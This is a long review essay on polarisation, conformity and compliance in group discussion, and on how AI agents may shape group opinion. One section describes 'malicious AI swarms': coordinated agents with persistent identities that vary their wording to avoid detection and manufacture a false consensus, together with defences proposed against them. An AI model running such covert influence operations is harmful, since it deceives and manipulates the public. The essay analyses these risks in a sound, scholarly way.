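The average error falls from 3 to 1, although Emil, who was right at the start, ends up wrong. The average estimate stays at 8 because everyone has equal influence. Even with unequal influence, people who only average their estimates cannot move beyond the highest or lowest first estimate, so the group cannot become more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start.

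Unequal influence can still make the average more or less accurate. If everyone gave Farah a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, all three would settle on 10, an error of 3. If Emil never changed his answer while the others kept averaging, they would eventually settle on 7 too. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) derives the general result that influence makes a crowd more accurate when accurate people carry relatively more weight, and less accurate when they carry less. Accurate people can carry more weight simply because they are less willing to revise their answers.

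The same process could bring political opponents together without any contact between them. Suppose the three people above belong to one party and three members of a rival party start at 3, 5 and 7, averaging 5. If members of each party influence one another equally, the gap between the party averages stays at 3. If the person who starts at 7 in each party holds firm, both parties end up at 7 and the gap disappears.

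In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) report an experiment in which participants answered factual questions on politically charged subjects and could revise their answers after seeing those of other members of their own party. Their answers became 35 per cent more accurate and moved closer to those of the other party. This is evidence against the claim that influence from like-minded people always increases polarisation.

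However, social influence does not always make a crowd more accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. The effect depended on how far influence was concentrated in a few people and on how the first estimates were distributed. Becker and colleagues' participants exchanged only numerical estimates, so their experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people argue.

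Factual estimates may also be a poor guide to questions of value, such as whether a country should admit more refugees. These questions have no correct answer for both parties to approach, and the members who are hardest to move may be the most committed rather than the best informed. If three people rate a policy 5, 5 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and the one at 7 never changes their rating, averaging eventually brings everyone to 7, so the process that made the factual estimates more accurate has polarised the group.

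People may answer factual questions differently depending on what they stand to gain. *Do you really believe that?* compared people's attitudes towards factual claims with estimates they were paid to get right. Around 15 per cent of Republicans strongly rejected the claim that temperatures had risen over the past century when asked about their attitude, but no such extreme group appeared in the paid estimates. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautioned that participants in the partisan experiment had been motivated to be accurate, and that groups trying to stir up controversy might behave differently.

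### Like-minded groups with rules

In 2012, the political scientists Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä tested whether the procedures of a deliberative event would prevent polarisation over immigration. They surveyed people in the Turku region of Finland and scored their opinions from 0 to 14, with higher scores more favourable to immigration. They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned supporters and opponents to like-minded or mixed groups. Each mixed group had four supporters and four opponents. The experiment had 207 participants in 26 groups. Every group had a moderator, a short factual briefing and written rules about respecting other people's opinions and giving reasons for one's own.

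Opponents of immigration in like-minded groups became 0.67 points more favourable to it, the opposite of what Sunstein's law predicts. Opponents in mixed groups moved further in the same direction, by 1.79 points. Supporters became slightly more favourable in like-minded groups, a small case of group polarisation, and did not change significantly in mixed groups.

The control group weakens the case for moderation. Opponents who only filled in the surveys became 0.49 points more favourable, so discussion in like-minded groups added only about 0.2 points. Supporters in the control group moved 0.51 points towards the middle, which makes the polarisation of like-minded supporters look larger. The experiment also had only five like-minded groups of opponents. It is good evidence that such groups need not become more extreme, but it only weakly supports the claim that discussion made their members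 more moderate.

Differences between the participants do not seem to explain who moved which way. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) later analysed the same experiment in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* and found that people who became more extreme had much the same social background, knowledge and feelings as those who became more moderate.

All the groups in Turku followed the rules, so the experiment could not show what the rules contributed. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, tested this by introducing deliberative norms into like-minded discussions, and found that the norms reduced the movement towards the extreme. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, likewise conclude that rules with moderation counteract polarisation in like-minded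 groups discussing the Swedish language in Finland. These findings are the most direct evidence that how people talk matters as well as who takes part. But a moderator who enforces rules also decides who speaks and for how long, so part of the benefit may come from the moderator rather than the rules.

Moderation in a group may also end when the group breaks up. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, like-minded groups of selfish participants made less extreme choices than individuals did, but the effect did not persist when the participants went back to deciding alone. They may have been following a group norm without adopting it as their own.

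### How far the evidence reaches ordinary chats

Few people chatting online have a moderator, a balanced briefing or rules about giving reasons. Hobolt and colleagues therefore doubt that results from deliberative events apply to ordinary political talk. In their own experiment, which had no strong rules, like-minded groups ended up more polarised than mixed ones. Luskin and colleagues agree that everyday discussion is very different from deliberation, and expect everyday discussion to produce more convergence and polarisation.

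Defenders of deliberation can reply that conditions that are rare today could become more common. Fishkin and colleagues point to automated moderators that can already run large numbers of small video discussions, and AI facilitators could do similar work in text chats. Organisers could also improve the procedures that committees and juries already have. This is a good answer to the claim that discussion inevitably polarises, but it does not help with private chats whose members want no moderator, or with groups that have to reach a decision. Deliberative polls avoid collective decisions because such decisions create pressure to agree.

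Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie accept part of this argument, allowing that outside administrators or independent information might dampen the shifts they saw in Colorado. The two sides disagree about how much the outcome depends on the group's members, the rules of discussion and the topic. If the mix of members matters most, America in One Room worked mainly because its groups were mixed, and rules will do little for a like-minded group. If the rules matter most, a like-minded group should stay moderate when its discussion is well run, even on questions of value.

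The evidence partly supports each of these explanations. In Turku, opponents of immigration moved more than a point further in mixed groups than in like-minded groups under the same rules, but those in mixed groups happened to start out more opposed, which gave them more room to move. Strandberg and colleagues found that rules made a difference among like-minded people. The partisans in Becker and colleagues' study became more accurate and less divided in groups without opponents or moderators, but only on questions with a correct answer. The case for moderation is weakest for like-minded people who discuss a question of values without rules, as the groups in Colorado did.

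## The case that people change what they say more than what they think

Members of a group can agree on an answer without all believing it. Stoner's groups reached unanimous answers, but many of the students held the same private opinions after the discussion as before. Some of those students had favoured the group's answer all along, and others had presumably just gone along with it. Social psychologists call going along outwardly "public compliance" and actually changing one's view "private acceptance". If much apparent consensus is compliance, people in a chat agree less than the transcript suggests, and a study that records only what they say will overstate how much discussion changes minds.

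### Asch's lines

The best-known evidence comes from experiments Solomon Asch published between 1951 and 1956, which used the line-matching task that Deutsch and Gerard later borrowed. One student sat among a group of confederates, and everyone answered aloud, with the student last or nearly last. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students in Asch's 1956 report repeated that answer on 36.8 per cent of those trials. About a quarter of the students never did.

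Asch then changed one feature at a time. When a single confederate gave the right answer, students made about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the dissenter chose a line that was even further off than the majority's. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) report that one dissenting opinion among AI advisers similarly eased the pressure to conform. When Asch let students write their answers down while the confederates still spoke aloud, errors fell by roughly two-thirds.

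Asch's students yielded less often when they wrote their answers, which suggests that most of the yielding was a change in what they said rather than what they thought. But when Asch interviewed the students, most of those who had yielded said they had come to suspect that their own eyes were wrong and the majority was right. Fewer said that they had known the right answer and hidden it. Deutsch and Gerard's students also yielded almost as often behind partitions as face to face. Their results probably differ from Asch's partly because they made half of their judgments from memory, after the lines had disappeared, and so had more reason to rely on other people.

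Most questions that groups discuss are more like the remembered lines than the visible ones, because nobody can check the answer by looking. *Shocking study shows how group pressure can be a very dangerous weapon* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which people in online video meetings conformed to the group's opinion on moral dilemmas, much as they do face to face. This extends Asch's finding to live online discussion, but it is weaker evidence that people say things they don't believe, because someone who learns that everyone else judges a dilemma differently has a fair reason to reconsider.

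### How silence can spread

Asch's students had to answer, whereas a member of a group chat can usually stay silent. Silence can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately reject a view but each believes that the others accept it. For example, everyone on a team may think a deadline is impossible but take the others' silence as a sign of confidence.

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how such a misperception can reinforce itself. In her theory of the spiral of silence, people fear isolation and constantly gauge which opinions are becoming more popular. Those who think they are in the minority tend to fall silent, which makes their side look smaller, so more of its supporters fall silent too. She developed the theory in the 1970s to explain public opinion in whole countries, but the same process could also occur in a small group.

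Suppose ten colleagues are discussing a move to an open-plan office, which six of them privately oppose. The four supporters always speak, and so does one opponent. Each of the other five opponents speaks only if opponents made up a large enough share of the speakers in the previous round. The minimum shares for these five are 40, 45, 52, 57 and 60 per cent. If all six opponents speak in the first round, they make up 60 per cent of the speakers, so they all keep speaking. The table shows what happens if the most hesitant opponent misses that round.

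| Round | Opponents who speak | Supporters who speak | Opponents' share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% |

By the fifth round, only one person, seemingly an eccentric, appeared to hold the view of a majority of six, although nobody had changed their mind. The outcome depended on one person's brief absence, and a secret poll at any point would have shown the group its mistake.

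People seem to overestimate how badly others will react when they disagree. PsyPost's *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* describes a series of studies in which some participants predicted how a member of their own party would react if they changed their views. In one study, these participants expected their partner to drop them for someone new 18.7 per cent of the time, but partners did so only 7.9 per cent of the time. According to PsyPost, those who expected a harsh reaction were also more likely to keep a changed view to themselves. They would therefore stay silent even in a group that would have tolerated them.

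There is less evidence for the whole loop. A 2018 meta-analysis by Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 66 studies and found that people are more willing to express a political opinion when they think others share it, both online and offline. This supports one step of the spiral, but it doesn't show that silence leads to more silence. Simulations can't show this either. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four-fifths of the AI agents in each group privately opposed a policy, and between 55 and 65 per cent conformed, whether the group had 10 members or 40. But the researchers had misled the agents about what the others wanted and told them to fit in, so the simulation assumes motives that still need to be demonstrated in people.

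### Politics among AI coworkers

Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University tested how the politics of a small chat affects what people say in it. Their study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in June 2026, and Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026) gives the main figures. Across two experiments, 360 American participants imagined that they had just joined a company and that three coworkers had invited them to an informal group chat. One coworker raised a topic, gave an opinion and asked for the newcomer's. The topics were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools, and each conversation lasted five rounds.

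The coworkers were AI agents, and the participants knew this from the start. Participants were randomly assigned to chats in which the agents consistently defended either liberal or conservative positions. A language model, GPT-5.2, then read each conversation and rated the participant's stated position from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative).

What participants said averaged +0.21 in conservative chats and −0.56 in liberal ones, a gap of 0.77 on a scale four points long. In the second experiment, participants also rated their own ideology before the chat. After adjusting for this, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38, a gap of 0.50. Participants' own ideology explained 22 per cent of the differences in what they said, and the politics of the chat explained 4 per cent. So people mostly spoke according to their convictions, but the politics of the chat shifted what they said by about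 an eighth of the scale.

Dolan (2026), in *People shift their political opinions to match the room*, takes the findings to suggest that what people say about politics does not always match what they privately believe. That may be right, but the figures fit persuasion equally well, since three coworkers who argue for gun control over five rounds may change someone's mind. The ideology rating came before the chat and covered politics in general, so it can't show whether participants' views on guns changed. Comparing conservative with liberal chats also doesn't show how far either moved people from what they would have said alone.

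Participants knew their coworkers were artificial and had no reason to fear being shunned by them, so real colleagues might exert more pressure. Whether people yield to a majority of AI agents at all is a separate question. On the other hand, participants were playing a new employee, and some of the gap may reflect the tact they thought such a person would show in the first week. The rating method adds uncertainty too, because a model rating the whole conversation could score a polite concession as a political position. Each chat had only one human member, so participants could not influence one another, which is a clear statistical advantage over most group experiments.

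Some people's statements also vary with their audience outside the laboratory. PsyPost's *Moral tone of right wing Redditors varies by context* describes an analysis of Reddit posts in which right-wing users expressed polarisation more strongly among fellow partisans than among the general public, while left-wing users expressed it equally strongly in both settings. The posts were not live exchanges, and they do not show whether users' private opinions differed from their public ones.

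### Telling compliance from a change of mind

To tell whether people have changed their minds or only what they say, researchers have to compare what people say in front of the group with what they say when the group can't find out. If participants rate their views privately before and after the discussion, researchers can check whether a change in what someone says publicly matches a change in their private rating.

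| Private view before | Statement in the group | Private view afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | In favour | Against | Compliance |
| Against | In favour | In favour | Change of mind |
| Against | Against | In favour | Change of mind that the person did not show |

The last row matters because influence can also be greater than it looks. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) summarises research by Serge Moscovici, Wendy Wood and others which found that majorities mainly win public agreement, while minorities change private judgments more than public behaviour. A lone dissenter who seems to have failed may therefore have persuaded people who don't want to be seen agreeing with them.

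Carlson and Settle (2016), in *Political Chameleons*, used all three measurements in an experiment on politics, although it took place face to face. Seventy American students answered fourteen political questions online, scattered through a long survey to make their answers harder to remember. Three days later, each joined what they thought was a focus group with two other students, who were in fact confederates following a Republican script with Democratic participants and a Democratic script with Republican ones. All three stated their opinions on the same questions, and the confederates disagreed with the participant on ten of them. Participants were randomly assigned to speak before or after the confederates. Three days after the session, all participants received the questions again online.

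Carlson and Settle counted an answer as "potential conformity" only if it crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the confederates, so moving from "strongly agree" to "agree" did not count. For "pure conformity", the participant also had to give identical private answers before and after the session, the pattern in the first row of the table. Potential conformity occurred at least once among 94.1 per cent of those who spoke last and 82.8 per cent of those who spoke first, and those who spoke last showed it significantly more often. For pure conformity, the shares were 65.2 and 52.2 per cent, and the difference in how often people conformed was not significant (p = 0.105). Nobody crossed the midpoint towards the confederates on more than four of the ten questions.

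More than half of the students who spoke first "conformed" to opinions they had not yet heard on the question at hand. They could have guessed the confederates' politics from earlier questions, but Carlson and Settle found no more conformity late in the session than early on. A simpler explanation is that people answer political questions inconsistently. On a question with only two options, someone who wavers will sometimes give one answer in the laboratory and the other both times at home. The effect of hearing the others first is therefore the difference between the two conditions, not the 58.7 per cent of all participants who met the strict standard. Only 46 students completed the final survey, so the comparison is between 15 people out of 23 in one condition and 12 out of 23 in the other.

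A delayed rating can make a sincere but temporary change of mind look like compliance. Participants in America in One Room answered privately and changed their answers considerably, but had mostly gone back to their old views ten months later. Forgetting the arguments would explain this at least as well as compliance would. An immediate private rating avoids that problem, but people may still feel bound by what they have just said to the group.

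Private ratings nevertheless rule out the claim that discussion changes only what people say. In their private answers, the Colorado groups moved apart and the Dallas parties moved closer together. Votes offer a further test, since nobody in a chat can see how a stranger marks a ballot. Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang (2021), in *Changing Opinions and Votes with Peer-to-Peer Communication*, put people into randomly composed chat groups before a ballot on rent control. They recorded how participants intended to vote, then asked after the ballot how they had voted. Participants updated their beliefs and took the others' expertise into account, as people do when they treat arguments as evidence. The votes were self-reported, but to researchers rather than to the people participants had chatted with.

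These results come from strangers who would probably never meet again and had little to lose by disagreeing. Compliance should be more common among colleagues or relatives, whom researchers rarely study in this way. Better data on the gap between what people say and what they believe are becoming available. *DEBATE* (2025) contains 29,417 messages from more than 2,792 Americans discussing 107 controversial topics, along with their privately reported opinions. Some experiments with AI agents now make the distinction too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, examined compliance and genuine changes of belief separately among 127 people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) recorded how far members said they agreed with their group's final description.

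### Whether public statements become private beliefs

People who go along with a majority in public may eventually come to agree with it in private. Someone who defends the majority's position at every meeting has to find reasons for it, and rarely hears their own view defended. *Targeting Behavior or Intention?* (2026) includes this possibility in a mathematical model in which each person has an expressed opinion and a private one. At each step, a person may meet a small panel of others. Someone whose two opinions match changes the expressed one only if the whole panel expresses the opposite. Once the two differ, the person goes back to expressing the private opinion if even one panel member expresses it. If the whole panel agrees with what the person now says, the private opinion changes as well.

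These rules make a few dissenters very valuable. If a share c of a large group expresses the majority view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of q people is unanimous in that view is

c^q.

In the model, a person who privately disagrees with the majority has to meet a panel of three who all express the majority view to change what they say, and another such panel to change what they think. When 90 per cent of the group express the majority view, the chance that all three panel members do is 0.9³ = 0.73, and the chance of meeting two such panels in succession is 0.53. When 60 per cent express it, these chances fall to 0.6³ = 0.22 and 0.05. The model reproduces Asch's finding that a single ally reduces conformity, but the step from saying to believing is an assumption.

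Some evidence supports that step. In the research on political backlash, 494 people wrote persuasive essays for the opposing party's position on a topic, and PsyPost reports that 147 of them, or 30 per cent, shifted their beliefs. But writing an essay takes more effort than typing "fair point" in a chat, and we can't tell from the figure alone how many would have shifted without writing anything. Brauer, Judd and Gliner found that repeating an opinion strengthens it, but their participants already held the opinions they repeated.

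Silence may have similar effects. Ohio State's *How ‘self-silencing’ your opinion may change behavior* (2025) describes a study suggesting that people with minority views may change their actions to follow the majority. Over longer periods, people's private political views can also move towards those of the people around them. *College students’ political views shift closer to their roommates’ views over time* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that students assigned a roommate with different politics tended to move towards the roommate's preferences by the end of the year. But roommates also share arguments, news and friends for months, and any of these could change a person's mind without that person ever saying something they didn't believe.

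### An experiment that could decide the matter

No study described so far varies both whether people state their opinions and who can see those statements, then tracks private opinions for long enough. An experiment that did so could first ask participants to rate several issues privately, with the questions hidden in a longer survey. A week later, each would join a live text chat whose other members argued against their view on one issue. Participants would be randomly assigned to state their opinion to the group several times, type it as often where only the researchers could read it, or just follow the discussion. A fourth group would instead chat about something unrelated, to show how much answers drift anyway. Everyone would then vote anonymously on which of two opposing campaigns should receive a real donation, and repeat the private ratings a day and a month later.

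If people mainly comply, opinions stated to the group should move towards the majority, while the hidden statements, the votes and the later ratings should look like those in the unrelated chat. If the arguments persuade them, all of these should move, whether or not the group can see them. And if people gradually come to believe what they say publicly, those who spoke to the group should at first keep their private opinions but end the month closer to the majority than those who only typed in private or read. The experiment would need far more people than Carlson and Settle had. Detecting a difference as large as theirs, 65 against 52 per cent, with the customary 80 per cent probability would take about 220 people in each condition, and more if several participants shared a chat.

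## Three views of AI agents in group discussion

Language models can now act as extra members of a discussion at very little cost, and researchers disagree about the likely effects. Some fear that whoever runs the agents could manufacture a consensus. Others hope that AI can help people find common ground they would otherwise miss. Sceptics expect neither effect to be large. The evidence cited for these views comes mainly from social media, written exchanges through a mediator, and election campaigns. None of these is a live group discussion, so applying any of the views to one requires extra assumptions.

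### Manufactured consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) set out the fear most fully in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's responses as they arrive. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

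Schroeder and colleagues argue that an agent with a memory can keep the same identity for a long time and become a familiar member of a community, whereas older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages. One operator can coordinate many such agents, each with its own wording and rhythm, so the accounts look independent both to readers and to software that searches for suspiciously similar behaviour. When people see many seemingly separate members agree, they conclude that most people hold the view and move towards it. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus".

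The last step is informational influence, and it makes sense when the voices really are independent. Suppose someone has no idea whether a claim is true, and five people who have each looked into it separately are right 60 per cent of the time. If all five say that it is true, the odds in its favour are

(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1,

which is a probability of 88 per cent. If the five accounts only repeat one such person's judgment, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. If an operator would have promoted the claim whether or not it was true, the agreement is worthless as evidence and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Someone who mistakes the operator's agents for five independent people will be 88 per cent sure for no good reason.

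Agents could also change what people say without persuading anyone. In the earlier example of the open-plan office, all six opponents kept speaking as long as none of them missed a round. If one agent that always speaks in favour of the move joins the discussion, opponents make up only 6 of the 11 speakers. The two most hesitant opponents then fall silent, others follow, and by the fourth round only one is still speaking.

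Some of what this account describes has already happened. Experiments since the 1950s have shown that people treat agreement as evidence. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, and AI-generated fakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024. According to the news report *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials and security researchers said that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts and coordinate their posts. The agents handled every stage with little human involvement, but the campaigns were crude.

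The rest is a forecast, because nobody has shown that agents can win a community's trust over a long period, keep improving their messages and thereby change what members believe. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expected teams of people and AI to come first, with people providing local knowledge and judgment. Showing that a campaign exists also doesn't show that it works. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality.

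Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, but they do not expect any defence to stop them completely. They propose that platforms continuously look for accounts whose behaviour coincides too closely to be chance, let outsiders audit the results, and test their detectors on simulated swarms. Users could choose to see warnings on suspicious posts, and people could prove that they are human while staying anonymous. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would share evidence of campaigns. Platforms would also stop paying for engagement that swarms generate. The most contentious proposal is to use openly labelled defensive agents against swarms, which the researchers themselves consider dangerous because a government could use the agents to suppress dissent.

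These defences suit large platforms better than small chats. Software that compares thousands of accounts has little data to compare in a private group of six, where checking members' identities would probably help more. Applying the fear to such a group would also require more evidence that people mistake agents for human members, or yield to them knowing what they are. The number of agents needed would also have to be small enough that they could plausibly join the group.

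### Common ground through a mediator

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people with different opinions agree on a joint statement. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The system works like a mediator who meets each party privately, then proposes something they might all accept.

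Groups usually have five members. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions. A second model, trained on how earlier participants ranked such statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes and shows the group the highest-ranked drafts.

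The members then rank these statements themselves and privately write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. Members rank those too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

The vote-counting method helps the system find compromises. Suppose five people are again discussing whether to close a town centre to cars, and the model has drafted three statements: close it, try closing it at weekends, or keep it open.

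| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Close | Weekend trial | Keep open |
| Two | Keep open | Weekend trial | Close |
| One | Weekend trial | Close | Keep open |

The weekend trial would come last if only first choices counted, but three of the five members prefer it to closing the centre, and three prefer it to keeping the centre open. A rule such as the Schulze method, which selects any option that beats each of the others head-to-head, therefore chooses the trial. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that members endorsed.

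The experiments had 5,734 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom and most of them from an online recruitment site. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, but participants' endorsement of them was still stronger when the researchers controlled for length. The comparison did not include professional mediators, who might have done better.

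Participants' own positions also changed. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of the question, so a group split 3–2 scores 20 and a group split 4–1 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one of the three main samples, the share of groups with everyone on the same side increased from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise in 75 further groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, so reading other people's views does not explain the change. The AI may not have been necessary, because opinions converged to a similar degree when the human mediator's statement won, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

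Some of this convergence could also be an example of Sunstein's law of group polarisation, because members' ratings moved on average towards the side that most of the group already favoured. The majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. However, the statements themselves did not neglect the minority. Minority members made up 29 per cent of these groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

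A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gives reason to doubt that reading. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups on five of them. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, against the initial majority, whereas Sunstein's law would predict the opposite. But this analysis was exploratory, the evidence for three of the five shifts was marginal, and opinions on Brexit did not move.

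Participants in the Habermas Machine study never talked to each other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people may be more honest when other members can't judge them. Keeping participants apart removes much of the pressure behind Asch's results, but it also removes the chance to build trust and empathy, which people may need to carry out what they agree. A facilitator in a live chat has to deal with people who interrupt, stay silent or have already committed to a position in front of the others, which the Habermas Machine does not. Its results therefore can't show whether live facilitation, which Parisi and colleagues tested in their charity experiments, will work.

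Agreement may be the wrong goal even in writing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the scholar Volpe's objection that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as free communication between people. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every opinion in it. High endorsement therefore does not prove that members agree on the issue. The ratings of members' own positions are better evidence of agreement.

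*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If those people stay away, a group may find common ground more easily because some likely dissenters are missing.

### Modest effects

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, make the fullest case that both the fears and the hopes exaggerate how easily people change their minds. They examine the 2024 elections, which many commentators had predicted generative AI would disrupt, and conclude that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more.

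They point out that persuading large numbers of people has always been difficult. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million voters whom campaigners considered persuadable received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. People come to an election with party loyalties, personal experience and friends' opinions, so a new message is only one influence among several. They also choose what to read, and most rely on a few sources they trust. Repeating a claim can make it more believable, but this effect disappears when people distrust the source.

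The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 fits this account. As Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They see the campaign as an example of the limits of human operators, which AI could overcome. But cheaper and better messages would not help much if the obstacle was that most people never saw the campaign's messages or had no reason to trust them.

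Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, including beliefs in conspiracy theories, but add that researchers paid the participants to have those conversations and that people might not seek them out otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that laboratory studies show measurable changes in belief, while evidence from real-world settings remains limited.

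Distrust of AI may not reliably protect people from being persuaded by it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. However, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them reduced political persuasion by about half. People may therefore care more about whether someone is trying to manipulate them than about whether a machine wrote the message. Both findings concern persuasion by AI in general rather than by several agents in a group, and neither kind of warning can help if the agents pass as people and nobody thinks to issue one.

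The case for modest effects is also weaker in a live group than in an election, because two of the obstacles that Simon and Altay describe largely disappear. Members of a five-person chat will probably read most of what the others write, whereas an advertisement competes for attention with everything else on a screen. Employees also can't leave a team meeting as easily as voters can ignore a campaign. When people do leave, those who disagree with the apparent majority may go first, which makes the remaining group look more united. Effects could still be small, since prior beliefs and outside influences still matter.

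A small average effect can also decide the outcome in a small, closely divided group. Suppose agents have a 5 per cent chance of changing each majority member's mind, independently of the others, and nobody in the minority moves. In a group split 3–2, one change is enough to reverse the majority, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³ = 0.14.

In a five-person group split 3–2, an effect on one person in twenty would reverse about one decision in seven. In a group split 4–1, at least two people would have to change their minds, and the chance of a reversal falls to 1.4 per cent. In a unanimous group it is about 0.1 per cent. The average change in opinion alone would not show this difference. The calculation leaves out any influence that the persuaded member has on the others, which could make a reversal more likely.

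### Where the three views disagree

The case for fearing manufactured consensus depends most on whether people yield to agents at all, and whether they still do when they know the agents are AI. Disclosure would be a strong defence if people yield only to agents that pose as human, but it would do little if they also yield to agents they know are AI. Simon and Altay's argument suggests that known agents should have less influence than human members, at least where people have reason to distrust whoever runs them.

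The number of agents also matters. A single ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, so even several agents may have little influence when one person openly disagrees with them. However, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* finds that people are less willing to adopt expressions from partners they think are AI, and that this reluctance weakens when agents make up a large share of the group.

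The test of the hopeful view is whether facilitation changes decisions. People may enjoy a well-run discussion and feel heard, yet make the same choice they would have made without help. The Habermas Machine changed people's stated positions, but its groups did not have to act on them. A live experiment would need to compare both the choices and the satisfaction of groups with and without a facilitator.

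Finally, the views differ over how long any effect lasts. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave their second ratings right after the session, so their agreement could have faded within days. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the effects of both AI and human persuaders decayed substantially within months. This decay supports the case for modest effects on public opinion, where people keep hearing other views. It is less reassuring for a committee that votes at the end of its meeting, because the decision stands even if members later return to their old opinions.

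## Does the mix of opinions in the group decide the direction?

Comparing the like-minded groups in Colorado with the mixed groups at America in One Room can't show how much the mix of members mattered, because the two events also differed in topic, rules and the information people received. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to like-minded or mixed groups and giving every group the same topic and rules. The Finnish experiment on immigration used this design with strict discussion rules, and Hobolt and colleagues used it in England with hardly any rules.

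### Labour and Conservative supporters on Zoom

Hobolt and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit supporters of Britain's two largest parties, and 724 people attended a video session between September and December 2021. Everyone watched a five-minute film about the New Plan for Immigration, a Conservative government plan meant to make it easier to remove asylum seekers who had arrived illegally. A few people then went straight to the final survey. The rest discussed the plan for 30 minutes in 86 groups of six to eight. A facilitator asked each member for a brief opinion, then spoke only to keep the conversation going. Five of the six facilitators did not know the purpose of the experiment.

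At each session, the researchers used the alphabetical order of first names to place people in like-minded or mixed groups. This is as good as random unless people's names are related to how discussion affects them. The mixed groups had equal numbers from each party. The researchers did not tell participants which party anyone supported, but most people in like-minded groups thought the others voted the same way as them, and few in mixed groups did.

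Participants privately rated the plan from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour) before and after the session. Conservatives initially averaged 7.8 and Labour supporters 2.2, a gap of 5.6 points. After the discussions, the gap was well over one point wider among people from like-minded groups than among people from mixed groups. Conservatives supported the plan more after talking to fellow Conservatives than after talking in a mixed group, and Labour supporters opposed it more after talking to their own side. The difference between like-minded and mixed groups is large for half an hour with strangers, especially on a policy that already divided the parties sharply.

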